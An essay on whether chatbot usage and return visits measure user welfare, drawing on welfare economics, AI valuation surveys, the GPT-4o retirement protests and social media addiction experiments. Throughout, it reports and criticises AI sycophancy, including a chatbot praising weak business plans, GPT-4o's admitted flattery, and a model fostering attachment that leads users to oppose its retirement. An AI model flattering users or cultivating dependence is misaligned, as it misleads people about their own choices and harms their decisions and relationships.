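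Hersch objects that the same platitudes support other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction. If an update raised return visits but lowered life satisfaction, Hausman's account would give no reason to trust the visits over the survey. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also finds their defence incomplete, even if preferences are good but fallible evidence of welfare.

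Unlike Hausman, Fumagalli holds that satisfying a person's preferences constitutes welfare, as long as the preferences are suitably informed and consistent. He also doubts that anyone can tell whether Hausman's conditions hold without relying on some theory of welfare. But the two largely agree about which choices to discount when a chatbot is flattering. Fumagalli's informed preferences require accurate information about the options, which the users in the invented example lacked. The second premise therefore matters more to the HH case than the dispute over what welfare is.

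### What defenders of choice can reply

A company that discounts its users' choices has to rely on someone else's judgement, and defenders doubt that judgement would be better. A reviewer at OpenAI would have at most a transcript, but the user knows whether she asked about a business plan in earnest, how much a kind reply helped at the end of an awful week, and what her sister is really like.

The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* describes the traditional liberal view as holding that people's choices are a reasonable indicator of how much they value what they choose. Sen doubts this because people with few options may lower their expectations. A lonely person might settle for a chatbot's praise in this way. But the chatbot may still be the best company available to that person, and taking it away wouldn't give them friends. This is a good reason to take such users'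 choices seriously, but it doesn't apply to the invented example, where users knew exactly what they wanted and were wrong only about the chatbot.

Defenders can also argue that companies and experts have blind spots and interests of their own. The staff who disliked HH's tone may have had different tastes from the public, and a company could call shorter replies healthier when it wanted to save money. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, the protests showed that the company had misjudged what some users valued. But a company with a target for daily users also has an interest in counting every extra visit as a benefit, and OpenAI later set its staff such a target.

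Another reply is that overriding people's choices is paternalism. Adults may be entitled to a flattering adviser even if it harms them. That would be a reason to offer a flattering mode to people who ask for it, but having a right to choose something doesn't make it good for the chooser. OpenAI also changed the default model for everyone without asking, so keeping the old version would not have overridden anyone's choice. And if a user wants to know what is wrong with a business plan, concealing its faults fails to respect that choice.

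Finally, users can leave a chatbot they dislike. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey in which 85.7 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4 per cent had used Google's Gemini, so at least 63 per cent had used both and could easily compare them. ChatGPT was the main tool for 58.2 per cent, against 25.4 per cent for Gemini. Defenders can take this preference as a considered judgment, though habit might also explain it. The freedom to leave protects users well against faults they notice, such as slowness or rudeness, but poorly against faults they can't detect. In the invented example, users free to switch would leave the candid version for the flattering one.

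### What generative AI is worth to consumers

Economists have used people's choices to estimate the consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the money value users place on it minus what they pay for it. Sales figures capture little of this value when most people pay nothing. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) argued that changes in consumer surplus are in principle a better measure of changes in well-being than GDP, especially for digital goods.

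Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,500 American users of AI tools in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money, which a computer drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting $p = Λ(α + β ln p)

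Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α and β are estimated from the data. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept, exp(−α/β). The researchers calculated the mean as the area under the demand curve, adding up the share of users who would refuse at each price from zero to $500. Someone who gives up a paid tool also saves the subscription fee, so the sum they ask for is already net of that fee.

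In March 2026 the median was $11.48 a month and the mean $124.50. The gap is so wide because some people value the tools very highly, and 12 per cent of respondents turned down whatever they were offered even at $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months gives the national total:

| Period | US users | Mean value per month | Surplus per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
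| 2024 | 82.3 million | $98 | $97 billion | Collis |
| July 2025 | 98.8 million | $98 | $116 billion | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 115.3 million | $124.50 | $172 billion | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |

The first two rows use the same value per user, so the total rises between them only because the number of users grew. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimates, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

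For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. Even if the survey overstated the tools' value several times over, users would be getting far more than they paid for. The survey may well overstate that value because its offers were hypothetical, but the $500 cap pulls the estimate down. The researchers also say their analysis is not a full welfare analysis, since it omits effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise.

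These figures are decent evidence that people value having AI tools, but very weak evidence of how much they value a single update. The survey measured the value of having all the tools rather than none, while a release decision is a choice between two versions of one tool. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and those who used more didn't value AI significantly more after the researchers controlled for other differences. The researchers think the tools may be close substitutes. If so, a typical user would lose much less from a worse version of ChatGPT than from losing AI altogether.

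Taking a share of the total would also be the wrong way to convert an engagement gain into money. If an update raised usage by 1 per cent, this method would value the gain at 1 per cent of $172 billion, or $1.7 billion a year. But that total includes the uses people would miss most, while the additional visits are ones they would have skipped with the old version.

A company could value a single version directly. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers would then pick one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least what the service cost to provide would get access at that cost, and the others would get nothing. A bid couldn't change the price, so participants did best by stating their true maximum. If a company ran this procedure with an old and a new version, the difference between the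 bids would be the value of the update in money.

The bids would still depend on what users believed. People in the invented example would bid more for the flattering version because they expect 4.9 from it and 2.0 from the candid one. In *PRISM-X*, participants bid right after each conversation, before they could find out how any advice turned out.

### Where the argument fits

The argument is strongest when users can soon check the result. A programmer who comes back the next day has already tested yesterday's answers by running the code, though subtle bugs may not have shown up yet. The argument is nearly as strong for translation when the user knows some of the other language, or when the recipient's reply shows that the message got across. It is weaker for a contract in a language the user can't read, because a mistranslated clause might go unnoticed until there is a dispute.

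A user's return is weak evidence that a chatbot's advice about her own conduct helped her. Suppose she asks whether she was right to walk out of a dinner with her sister, and the chatbot, having heard only her side, says she was. She can't find out what would have happened if she had apologized. If her sister stops calling, she may take that as proof that the chatbot was right. The advice has changed the beliefs she would use to judge it, so her return the next day shows little more than that she liked the answer.

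People place a monetary value on using AI for both technical help and self-expression, which includes relationships and reflection. With other differences held constant, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used AI for technical help were 6.4 percentage points less likely to accept money to give it up. For those who used it for self-expression, the figure was 4.3 points, on weaker statistical evidence. These answers don't show whether people based their valuations on results they had tested or on advice they welcomed.

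Both programmers and people with family quarrels used HH. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't break down the additional visits by use, so the argument can't establish how many of them were benefits.

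## What users would want on reflection

If a user comes back to a chatbot because she believes its flattery, her choice rests on a false belief. A company could instead ask what she would choose after thinking it over with the relevant facts, which is called her reflective preference. Philosophers have described at least four versions of reflective preference, though people often speak of it as a single thing, and the differences matter when a chatbot flatters.

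### Four versions of reflective preference

A hypothetical user, Marta, wants to leave her job and put $20,000 of savings into an umbrella repair shop. The plan is weak because a new umbrella costs less than a repair. The chatbot tells her the plan is brilliant, and she returns the next day to talk about it again. On reflection, would she want the chatbot to have praised the plan?

One way to answer is to ask how Marta feels about her own desires. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things, such as a cigarette, from desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that she didn't want to smoke. That smoker's desires conflict when she lights up, but Marta's don't. She wants encouragement and is glad she looks for it, because for years she let her family talk her out of things. By Frankfurt's test she endorses the praise, even if she doesn't know that her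 plan is weak.

Another answer is to correct her preferences for error and haste. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that what counts is what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Two years later the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test, in which the person goes over the facts repeatedly and vividly, and only the desires that survive count as rational. If Marta knew the facts, she wouldn't open the shop, but she might still prefer the flattering reply. A candid reply would be of no use to her because she would already know what it said, while the compliment would be pleasant and could no longer mislead her. Under Brandt's test, her taste for the compliment might or might not fade once she had dwelt on the fact that the chatbot praises nearly every plan.

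In 1986, Peter Railton avoided this oddity by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The informed Marta knows that the actual Marta will believe the praise and spend her savings. She may also know that the actual Marta gives up when people criticise her harshly. She would probably advise a reply in which the chatbot acknowledges what is appealing about the idea, points out the price of new umbrellas, and suggests trying a market stall for a few weekends before resigning.

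Finally, one can wait and see what Marta thinks later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they interact with AI, writes this as a quantity

D(τ; θ_T)

where τ is what happened and θ_T stands for her preferences at the time T when she looks back. D is high if she now thinks that some readily available alternative would have been better, and low if she stands by what happened. The result depends on T. After one year, with the shop closed and the money gone, Marta bitterly regrets the advice. After five years, in a job she got through one of her customers, she may say it was the best thing she ever did.

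So Marta endorses the praise by Frankfurt's test, may mildly prefer it by Harsanyi's, rejects it by Railton's, and changes her mind about it over time. Railton's question is closest to the one a company faces, since the company also has to choose a model for Marta as she is, with her savings and her trust in the chatbot. But because nobody can interview the fully informed Marta and a company can easily survey the real one later, the company will be tempted to treat her later endorsement as informed advice.

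### How economists discount some choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a method that stays as close as possible to what people actually choose. They describe a choice by two things: the options, and the conditions under which the person chooses. Conditions such as the time of day, or which option is the default, can affect the choice although a planner would treat them as irrelevant to welfare. An option x then ranks above y only if the choice holds under all conditions:

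x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

If a person picks x under some conditions and y under others, Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks neither above the other. They accept this ambiguity so that the method never overrules anyone's choice.

Bernheim and Rangel reduce it by discarding suspect choices, in which the person misperceived her options. She may not have been paying attention, may have forgotten something relevant, or may have forecast the consequences wrongly. For instance, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and some are killed, but their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence from psychology or brain science that a choice is suspect, but also simpler signs, such as the person saying she misunderstood, or a short test showing that she had ignored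 something critical.

Suppose Marta has chosen between a candid and a flattering version of the chatbot on four occasions:

| Occasion | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Two unlabelled replies about her shop, side by side | Flattering |
| The settings page, on a weekday morning | Candid |
| The settings page, late at night after an argument | Flattering |
| After reading how often each version praises bad plans | Candid |

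Taken together, these choices don't rank the two versions. An analyst could justifiably exclude the side-by-side choice, because Marta thought both replies were honest assessments, and a short test would show this. But when she chose late at night, she knew that one version was flattering, and she wanted comfort. She made no error about the options, so the analyst should keep that choice, and the two versions are still unranked.

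Bernheim and Rangel argue that Marta cannot settle the matter by deciding which of her choices should count, because that decision is another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular mood. If she makes it in the morning, she is at a distance from the moment when she needs comfort, and the dispute is over whether that distance improves her judgement or blinds her to the need. Counting how often she chooses each version does not settle the matter either, because she may think best on a rare occasion, such as when she has just read the figures on bad plans.

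### Whether there is an inner chooser to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the practice in behavioural economics of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this practice pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, where faulty attention, memory and self-control distort what the agent wants. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe in an inner agent with complete and consistent preferences of its own.

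When people's choices conflict, it can be hard to say which one is the mistake. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of sound reasoning. So even flawless reasoning may not reveal a hidden preference of Joe's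 between cake and fruit.

Marta's late-night choice is like Joe's. She knows all the facts about the two versions, and there may be no further truth about whether she "really" prefers comfort or candour. But Infante and colleagues allow that some mistakes are uncontroversial, as when customers buy the same electricity on a more expensive tariff because the price lists are confusing. Marta's belief in the shop is similarly mistaken by her own standard, since she wants it to make money and it won't. Saying so doesn't require any assumption about an inner agent. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about how warm a chatbot should be than against claims about whether it should tell users that a bad plan is good.

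Bernheim and Rangel may escape part of this criticism because they don't claim to recover anyone's true preferences; their method relies on choices simply because they are choices. Infante and colleagues still consider the method closely related to the practice they criticise, since it discards choices made with impaired reasoning. They acknowledge, though, that it leaves options unranked when the remaining choices conflict. Thoma (2021) finds Sugden's critique powerful and thinks such accounts must be rethought, starting with their normative foundations, to be even minimally plausible.

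Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that anyone needs one. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge immediately afterwards. These facts are enough to show that she would not binge if she were fully rational. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops the same idea by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another, whatever mental process produced them. This definition works for the woman who binges but not for Marta. The chatbot has misinformed Marta so thoroughly that her beliefs, hopes and plans are all consistent with each other, so one can find her mistake only by comparing her beliefs with the facts.

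In *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack, but maintain that his example makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent. Sugden would rather economists ask what opportunities people have and let people choose for themselves. For a chatbot, this would mean offering both versions, honestly labelled. In *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), Bernheim answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative has its own limits. One limit in the chatbot case is that a company offering both versions still has to pick a default for everyone who never opens the settings page.

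### When the company gains from the answer

Infante and colleagues describe this literature as advice to a benevolent planner, such as a cafeteria director who wants only what is good for her customers. A chatbot company, by contrast, makes money from some answers and loses it from others. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report in which a person who worked on GPT-4o says that training on users' feedback gave daily use "a 'wow' bump". In December 2025, months after the trouble with HH, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", though by then he believed OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of the method. Still, a company whose income depends on its chatbot's answers has an obvious reason to treat a user's enjoyment of flattery as a considered choice and her later complaint as a passing mood.

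The company's interest can also lead it to discount users' preferences too much. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* records that OpenAI described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". This may well be right, but the claim also suited OpenAI, which wanted people to move to its new model. The preferences it discounted were those of users who relied on GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a post in which one of these users compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and says, "I know what you want!"

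Bernheim and Rangel's method suggests some protection against both temptations. They want analysts to discount a choice only because the person misunderstood her options, never because they disapprove of what she picked. They also note that anyone who doubts a classification can rerun the analysis with the disputed choices included. A company could write down its rule for discounting choices before an A/B test begins, apply it equally to choices that raise and lower engagement, and report the results with and without the discounted choices. For example, it could discount every side-by-side choice by a user who can't say which version praises weak plans more often, whichever reply she picked. If the new version wins only when those choices are counted, the gain probably depends on users not knowing what they are choosing. The company would still hold the data and write the test questions,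 so the results would be more credible if outsiders ran the test.

### Ways to observe reflective preference

A month after a conversation, a company can show users the reply again and ask how good it was. By then Marta may know whether anybody wants umbrellas repaired. But the company can't easily reach the people who left in the meantime, and those who stayed have had another month of the chatbot's opinions, which may have affected their judgement. The question can also affect the answers. Infante and colleagues point out that people who rate their satisfaction with life give too much weight to whatever they are currently thinking about. A survey about a chatbot makes them think about the chatbot.

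Like other surveys, surveys about regret can capture only the harm that people have noticed. In the earlier example of business plans, users pursued 7 bad plans per hundred with the candid chatbot and 56 with the flattering one. Suppose that after six months, four of the seven users with the candid version have realised that their plan was bad. Only four of the 56 with the flattering version have realised it, because the chatbot has kept telling them that slow sales are normal. A survey would find the same amount of regret with both versions, though the flattering one has led eight times as many people into bad plans. People may also wrongly blame good advice for an unlucky result.

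Users can also choose settings in advance, such as an instruction to point out mistakes even when that hurts. Bernheim and Rangel use such commitments as a guide in cases of addiction, because drug cues distort the choices addicts make in the moment. But advance choices depend on circumstances too. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, whatever the time of delivery. Marta's settings may likewise reflect how confident she felt on the day she chose them.

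People may also be poor at saying what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the main reason for wanting AI help with a piece of writing, but urgency barely correlated with when they chose it. The effort a text required correlated with their choices at about 0.6, yet users ranked it lower. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions. Many didn't realise this and delegated to the less accurate of the two resulting agents. So the thought a user puts into a written instruction doesn't necessarily make it more authentic than a choice.

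Paying to limit one's own use is harder to dismiss as evidence of what users want on reflection. A woman who pays $5 a month for a program that closes the chatbot after half an hour evidently thinks she would otherwise use it too much. The two-self model of platform users, in which an impulsive self and a deliberate one compete for control, predicts this behaviour. But only people who recognise a problem, doubt their own willpower and have money to spare will pay. A time limit also restricts how much someone uses a chatbot without making it more honest, so Marta could still hear in five minutes a day that her shop will succeed.

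Each of these methods assumes the user already has a considered view. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses conversations with a language model to help people clarify what they want from AI, says that preferences in new situations are often formed during reflection. This makes guided reflection useful, but it also lets the guide influence the result. A user who has never considered whether she wants candour or comfort might reach different views depending on which model asked her. A company could check for this by randomly varying the interviewing model and seeing whether the answers change.

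### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but protests led it to restore the old model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and larger protests followed. These protesters had heard the arguments against a flattering model, lost it once and tried its successors, and they still wanted it.

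*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Using another OpenAI model to classify them, it found explicit reasons for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879. Each post could count towards up to two reasons:

| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or the relationship | 37% |
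| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Help with work, study or creative projects, and shared history | 11% |

Many of these users endorsed their own attachment. Lai, who studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the August protest, quotes one that defended the connection between humans and AI as "a bond that matters". Another user told Altman to take such bonds as "a measure of success", according to the report that Low reposted. By Frankfurt's test, these people approve of the desire that brings them back, unlike the smoker who wishes she could stop.

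The protesters also do fairly well on the corrections for haste and ignorance. Six months separated the two protests, and by February the newer models came with a "friendly" style and controls for warmth (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI had publicly admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had been sycophantic. But users could know this without knowing when the model had flattered them, and a social media post doesn't show whether its author had found out. Posts show even less about Railton's question. One user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and a fully informed adviser might have told that person to keep using it. The families who have sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions believe that GPT-4o gravely harmed other users.

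The protesters are also an unusual sample of users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and she warns that people write for an audience and may amplify their grief. OpenAI said before the retirement that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. This figure may understate the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. People who missed GPT-4o for a week and then forgot about it had little reason to post, so the later endorsements we can see come mainly from people who still cared.

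If we take the loyalists' endorsement at face value, the pleasure and support they got from GPT-4o were real benefits, and at least some of their return visits count as benefits too (in the notation used for HH, k was above zero for them). OpenAI would then have had good reason to keep the model available on request, but not to make it everyone's default. Their endorsement does not vindicate HH, because many of them had used GPT-4o for months, while HH was live for about three days, and the model they later defended was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

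Even at face value, much of what they endorsed wasn't flattery. About 13 per cent of the posts in Lai's sample mentioned practical reliance on the model, such as using it as a partner in a creative business, while 27 per cent expressed attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes one comment from a user who missed the old model because its successor reasoned badly and contradicted itself. Posts about rights aren't evidence of benefit, because people can object to losing a choice even if the option they chose didn't make them better off. In Lai's data, posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about rights, but not significantly more likely to express grief.

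The endorsement is weaker evidence if GPT-4o helped to produce it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. OpenAI may not have intended this. It trained GPT-4o on which replies people preferred, and people tend to prefer replies that make them feel understood. A psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez says that feeling accepted releases hormones that make us feel good, and that a chatbot may make people feel accepted when nobody else does. A person who has felt accepted by a chatbot every evening for a year will naturally defend it.

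A preference can't be disqualified just because the chatbot helped create it, or hardly any preferences would survive. Friends make us value their company, and a music teacher succeeds if her pupils come to love music they once found dull. How the preference came about seems to matter, as does whether it depends on something the person would object to if she knew. A user who values GPT-4o because it responded patiently while she practised difficult conversations can learn how OpenAI trained it and still have the same reason to value it. If she values it because its replies convinced her that her friends were against her and only it understood her, her endorsement rests on a belief the model gave her and should count for little.

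A company could test how much using a model leads people to endorse it by changing the end of the three-month experiment described earlier, in which one group gets a flattering model and another a candid one. It would let both groups use both models for a while, instead of moving everyone to the candid one, and then ask which they wanted. If both groups mostly chose the flattering model, that would be good evidence that their preference doesn't depend on which model they were used to. If each group mostly chose the model it had started with, the loyalty would largely reflect habit and attachment, and people would probably become loyal to a candid model too.

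The GPT-4o protesters had already become used to their model, like the students who wanted $7.12 to give up a mug. Their distress is a strong reason for companies to retire models carefully, because losing one hurts regardless of what created the attachment. But whether to release such a model depends on whether future users would be better off than if they had never had it, and people can sincerely grieve for a model that didn't make them better off.

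## What social media research shows about engagement and welfare

Researchers have studied social media for longer than chatbots. Several experiments have measured both how much people used a platform and whether using it made them better off, or at least whether they wanted what they got. The results are easier to interpret with a model of how people can use a platform more without being better off.

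### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person going through a feed of posts or videos. They assume that the company behind the feed wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from the company misreading its users rather than from greed.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two selves. She uses system 2 to think ahead and knows through it what a visit is worth to her, while system 1 makes her react to whatever is on the screen. They compare her to a party guest who may eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and still hope that the host won't refill it.

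The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while she still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which they call its moreishness.

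After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 takes over, and the user leaves if she has had enough. System 2 also governs the decision to open the platform, which the user does only if the whole visit seems worthwhile, including the part system 1 will control.

A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants more. She has a 1 − q chance of being done after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings her a net value of v̄ − W. In the second phase she has had enough but stays for as long as system 1 likes what it sees, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives the expected net value of a visit, E[S], and its expected length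 in items, E[T]:

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away, and both the value she gets and the length of her visit are zero. The term with p lowers the value and lengthens the visit. So when a company makes its feed harder to stop using and changes nothing else, people use it more and get less out of it.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 3 and q is 0.8:

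| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0, because she no longer visits |

A company that looked only at usage would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the highest usage gives the user a net value of zero. In this example, that happens at 15 items per visit.

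Visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, visits again grow from five items to nine, but their value rises from 10 to 18. The company can't tell from a visit's length whether it is worth 6 or 18. If it assumed 18, it would credit the update with a gain of 8 when the user had lost 4. In the notation used for HH, G would be 8 and k −0.5.

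In this model, return visits measure benefit better than minutes spent, since system 2 decides whether to come back. But the user in the table keeps coming back while the value of her visits falls from 10 to 1, so the return rate can stay stable even when nine tenths of the benefit is lost. The model also leaves out habit. If she opens the app without thinking, her return doesn't show that the visit has any value to her.

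Content that is hard to put down may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad for the user. Suppose v̄ is 3 + p instead of 3, so that quality rises with moreishness. As p rises from zero to 0.55, the length of a visit grows from 5 items to 6.2 and its value to the user rises from 10 to 11.5. As p rises further, the value falls while the length keeps growing, to nearly 20 items. Because engagement rises throughout, it is a good guide to value over the first part of this range and a bad one over the rest.

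Usage and value can also diverge when the user has perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If p is zero and the span q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the value per item v̄ falls from 3 to 1.8, visits double from five items to ten, but their value drops from 10 to 8.

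Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies survey a few users after their sessions to learn what kind of content the companies have. If q is greater than p and v̄ is more than twice W, longer sessions are worth more on average. If p is greater than q, the value of a session declines as it runs past a certain length. A company could also ask users how long they had meant to stay.

In the model, a person's welfare is defined by system 2's verdict, and any pleasure that system 1 takes in the extra items doesn't count. Infante and colleagues would object that this assumes an inner rational agent, whose existence they doubt. Someone who thinks idle pleasure counts would estimate smaller losses than those in the table. The model shows that usage and considered value can move in opposite directions, but only experiments can measure how often this happens.

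### What it costs to steer an algorithm

A user who dislikes her feed could try to change it by ignoring what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to think for this to be worth doing. In this model, her deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive system 1 determines for how long. An engagement-maximising algorithm then chooses the next item based on her earlier decisions. Items of type a hold everyone's attention longer, but type b rewards her more.

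To get fewer items of type a, she has to refuse them often enough to make type b the more engaging choice for someone like her. If most other users favour type a, refusing pays only when

τ > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where τ is roughly the number of interactions she takes into account. Suppose b is worth 10 to her and a is worth 8. Each refusal costs her 8 now and can gain her only 2 in each later interaction, so she has to look more than five interactions ahead. If a is worth 9.5, she has to look more than twenty ahead. A less patient user accepts a every time, and the company's records show a satisfied customer.

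Shirali finds that a button for signalling disinterest would help even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. The user could show what she wants while giving up less of what she is offered. If option a holds her attention twice as long as option b and pressing the button carries a penalty of 1, the horizon in the first example falls from 5 to 3.5.

These results weaken the argument that users would have changed their behaviour if they disliked what they were getting. They may know exactly what they want and still find it too hard to resist what they are offered.

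### What happens when people cut down

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with a randomly chosen control group. The people who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

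Their subjective well-being, a survey index of how people feel about their lives, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026). If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile.

After the experiment, people who had been paid to leave Facebook for a month used it much less than the control group and placed a lower monetary value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. Participants' earlier valuations may have reflected habit, or a poor guess about life without Facebook.

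In another experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to separate habit from poor self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less made people want them less later. This kind of habit isn't necessarily harmful, since it can also form when people learn how to benefit from something.

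To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. Nobody was paid to use the feature, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

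Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes, which come directly from the experiment, this estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. It is also an average across people who varied widely. In their 2026 brief, they report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

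If about a third of use is time that people would rather not have spent, a company can't count every minute as a benefit. It also can't discount every engagement gain by a third, because the 31 per cent describes all existing use, and the unwanted share of the minutes that an update adds could be anywhere from none to all.

The brief proposes distinguishing engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict it. A company could let randomly chosen users set limits on their use before and after a change. If usage rose and users relaxed their limits, they probably wanted the extra time. If usage rose but they tightened their limits, the change probably made it harder for them to stop. Allcott and colleagues want more research on this distinction because policymakers and courts need it.

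In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The verdict, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, supports the claim that a company can harm someone with features that increase use. But the jury didn't estimate how much of the extra use benefits people in general, so the verdict adds little to the experimental evidence on that question.

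### Users who would rather a platform didn't exist

A person with perfect self-control can still use a platform she wishes nobody had invented. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility for TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial incentive to answer truthfully.

Researchers usually value a platform by asking how much one person would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. But a student who quits Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and jokes that they have all seen. Her price for leaving then includes compensation for being left out, a loss caused by the platform's popularity.

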